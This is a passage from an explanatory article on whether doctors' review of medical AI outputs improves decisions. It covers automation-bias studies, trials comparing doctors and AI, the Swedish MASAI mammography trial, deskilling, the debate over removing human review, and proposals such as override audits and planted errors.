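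When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in 19.8% of cases, the moderately experienced in 24.8% and the most experienced in 45.5%. These three figures estimate c, the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers correct. The most experienced radiologists corrected more than twice the share that the least experienced did, but they still failed to correct over half of the errors.

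The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in clinics. Its AI was wrong 12 times in 40, much more often than real products are, and nobody's health depended on the answers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans. However, false AI findings did not change how often the very experienced readers rated a scan as unremarkable.

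A smaller study in the British breast-screening service raises more doubt about whether human reviewers catch AI errors. Ten readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The lack of a prompt seems to have stopped the readers from looking for cancers they could usually find unaided. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary screening.

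Training and explanations are the usual remedies for reviewers following bad AI advice, but neither has worked reliably. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those whose AI gave flawed advice in three of six cases averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, against 84.9% for those who had accurate advice throughout. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not stop flawed advice from lowering scores. In an American study led by Sarah Jabbour, biased AI predictions cut the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss.

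Wrong advice from a person may mislead people as much as wrong advice from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A junior doctor can also be misled by deferring to a mistaken consultant, but an AI, unlike a consultant, can advise thousands of doctors at once.

Doctors can also trust software too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet giving them its output did not improve their average performance, because they gave it too little weight. So c can be too low and o too high, and trying to fix one could worsen the other. For example, telling doctors to be more sceptical would probably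 raise both.

### Doctors alone, AI alone and the two together

If reviewers reliably kept the AI's good answers and fixed its bad ones, doctors with AI would do better than AI alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists the results of three randomised trials that allow this comparison.

| Trial | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
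|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Decisions about care, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Right diagnosis among the top ten, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The 2024 trial attracted attention because GPT-4 did so well alone and helped the 50 physicians so little. Nobody measured why, but the physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression. AI helped doctors more in the 2025 trials, and in the trial on care decisions, doctors using AI almost matched the AI alone. The doctors did not improve on the AI's own score in any of the three trials.

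All three trials used models that are now several generations old. The 2026 studies on the same list report even better results for AI alone. For instance, in 76 real emergency-room cases, OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis 67.1% of the time, against 55.3% for physicians. But these studies compare doctors with AI and don't test the two together, so they can't show whether human review of a stronger model helps or hurts. Most of the studies also gave the AI a tidy written case or an actor's answers, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or hide how much they drink.

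Research outside medicine has found similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

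One experiment shows that an AI's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether human review improves decisions. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, and people with the final say over the AI's answers scored 69%, four points worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. In the model's terms, a was the same in both tasks, while c and o depended on how well the reviewers knew the subject. This supports the professions' insistence on a qualified reviewer, but only for tasks where the qualification still gives people an advantage.

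Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the data. Across 420 papers, they again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, which suggests that having a person recheck everything may be a poor use of that person's time. However, this is a correlation across very different experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of their agents' work.

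Neither analysis proves that hospitals should drop their doctors whenever a study favours the AI. The benchmark is the better performer, chosen after the results are in, which slightly inflates its score. A hospital has to know beforehand whether its doctors or the AI will do better with its own patients.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a division of labour between AI and radiologists in breast screening, and the AI-supported screening found more cancers with much less reading work. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or the usual two would read it.

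Detecting more cancers would be of little benefit if the software also led radiologists to overlook dangerous ones. The trial's final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support raised this rate by at most 20%, and the data rule out an increase of more than 18%. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), with no increase in false alarms.

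MASAI is the best evidence that a health service can remove some human review without harming patients, but at least one radiologist still read every scan, so it doesn't support removing all review. It also doesn't show whether the additional detections save lives, since some of the cancers might never have caused harm. A company that wanted to clear normal mammograms without a radiologist would need another trial, though it could use MASAI's risk scores to choose which scans to start with.

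### Loss of skill

A reviewer's c may also fall over the years if doctors forget how to work without the software. The most cited evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The doctors still did some examinations without it, and the share of these in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

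Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cautions that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou also notes that the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI, and afterwards did not differ significantly from the starting rate.

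The Norwegian trial had 13 doctors, so it could have missed a modest decline. Its results for experienced doctors would be hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different growths. The Polish finding is therefore a reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but it is weak evidence that they will lose their skills.

Students, who have no skill to lose yet, may be more affected by how the software works. Bihorac reports a trial with medical students in China, in which one AI gave answers on request and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after they lost access, 24.6% of those who had used the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had worked alone. The test used only one case, but it suggests that professions worried about their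 juniors' skills could benefit more from changing the software than from banning it.

### Emanuel's case against the human in the loop

Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors draw the most radical conclusion from this research, arguing in an August 2026 *JAMA* article that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work will tend to make the care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their evidence, which includes the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. They blame loss of skill and doctors' distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts. They also point to chess, where teams of people and computers once beat computers alone but no longer do.

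In an interview in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel imagines an AI that is right 99.9% of the time and says that doctors who correct it would be more likely to introduce errors than to find them. This is consistent with the simple model, in which a reviewer who fixed 40% of that system's errors would have to spoil fewer than one in 2,500 of its correct answers to improve decisions overall. But the argument holds only if doctors keep overruling an excellent system at a noticeable rate. Doctors who had learned to trust it might hardly intervene, and their review would then do little good or harm.

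A bigger weakness is that nobody has shown 99.9% accuracy in ordinary practice. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies did not examine real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". The authors admit that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and attribute the lack of real-world trials to liability, regulatory and payment rules. Two of them also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic that uses AI, and his father Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI.

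Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI often beats doctors when given a well-organised set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he doubts that such cases make up most of a doctor's work. He draws a comparison with a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door, then discovers that the doorman also did other useful things. Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler reply in the same post that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone.

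They also cite a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment. A physician then saw the patient and could consult the AI's advice. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is better evidence than another written case would be, because the AI had to gather the facts itself. Still, the physicians did not necessarily read the advice, so the results may reflect the effect of ignoring the AI more than the effect of reviewing its advice carefully.

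The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people, and he called medicine an art. The association's August framework makes physicians responsible for weighing risks and for decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals. Neither Whyte nor the framework disputes the claim that reviewers can lower accuracy. If Emanuel is right about a particular task, the AMA would have to say how many additional errors it would accept to keep a physician involved, which it has not done.

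Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, make a more careful version of the AMA's case in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that a human must still be responsible for the treatment decision, however accurate AI becomes, because AI cannot accept risk or answer for the outcome. For an 85-year-old with a slow-growing tumour, surgery might add two years of life or ruin the years she has left, and no database contains the right answer because it depends on what she wants. The argument is strong for choices like hers but weak for renewing a stable patient's blood-pressure pills, where patients mostly want the same thing.

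### Taking the blame for a system

Being responsible for an outcome makes sense only for someone who could have changed it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over what the system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

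A crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her description fairly well. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The software had failed to recognise her in time, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking in that mode. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but her employer had assigned her to watch a machine that almost never needs help, a job that people are known to do badly.

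Doctors increasingly describe their own position in similar terms. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) imagines a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while the AI flags it as probable cancer. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. Overriding it takes time to document and explain, and the specialist could be sued if the AI was right. The paper argues that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who lack the time to guarantee it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) cites research in which people consistently held physicians more liable for harm in such cases than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. In the Alabama case about heart-screening software, the developer escaped liability because its licence left the final decision to doctors.

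The professions claim that somebody must answer for each decision, and a named doctor does give the patient someone to sue and the board someone to discipline. But if the doctor could not realistically have caught the software's error, punishing the doctor will not prevent the next one, and it may reduce the pressure on the developer to fix the software.

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of public agencies' algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without making them safer. For example, an agency that doubts whether software should decide who gets bail can add a human reviewer and use the software anyway.

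Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case. Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers, since the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did resist wrong scores. But their example supports his proposal, because only a study of their actual decisions showed that their judgment was worth keeping.

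### What could make review real

Time is the most basic requirement. At 1.2 seconds a claim, Cigna's doctors could have caught only obvious errors. Giving every case more time may be impractical, but reviewers can spend more time on some cases than others. A doctor with an hour to review 120 AI outputs can spend 30 seconds on each, or six minutes on each of the ten riskiest. Rajpurkar proposes something similar for radiology, where AI would read the cases in which its confidence is high and clinicians would handle the rest. The AI may be wrong even when its confidence is high, so someone should also check a random sample of the cases that skip review.

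Reviewers also need information that the software has not shaped. The British screening readers found far more of the cancers the AI had missed when they could not see its prompts. This favours asking for the doctor's opinion before showing the AI's, as Utah could do while physicians still approve each renewal. The evidence for that order is mixed. In one experiment described by Bihorac, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became less reliable, and recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy. *From Tool to Teammate* reports that physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, with no significant difference between the two orders.

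A physician's opinion can also influence the AI's. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from that trial, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but in 3% when it answered first. A doctor who consults an AI after stating a view may mistake a repetition of that view for independent confirmation. Bihorac suggests that hospitals have the doctor and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's. Reviewers gain even more independence from evidence the software lacks, such as a physical examination or, for the Allegheny screeners, the caller's account.

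Finally, Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a safety indicator. The rate alone is ambiguous, because a reviewer who never overrules the software may be lazy or the software may be excellent. Someone also has to check whether the overrides are correct. In the illustrative example, reviewers overrule about 10% of answers when the AI is 80% accurate, and 77% of those overrides are corrections. At 95% accuracy they overrule about 5%, and only 41% are corrections. If errors are equally harmful, review improves accuracy exactly when it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. A hospital can therefore tell whether review helps by auditing a sample of overrides, without knowing the AI's overall accuracy.

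Such an audit would miss the errors that reviewers let through. To catch these, airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. A hospital could likewise plant wrong AI outputs in its reviewers' queue and withdraw them before they affected a patient. A precise estimate would take time, since 50 planted errors would measure a c of 40% only to within about 14 percentage points.

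Radiology practices that follow the American College of Radiology's standard already record when doctors override AI, and they could check those overrides against biopsies or later diagnoses. A profession that did this routinely could show a regulator which decisions still need its members, but it would also have to publish the results for tasks where their involvement makes decisions worse.
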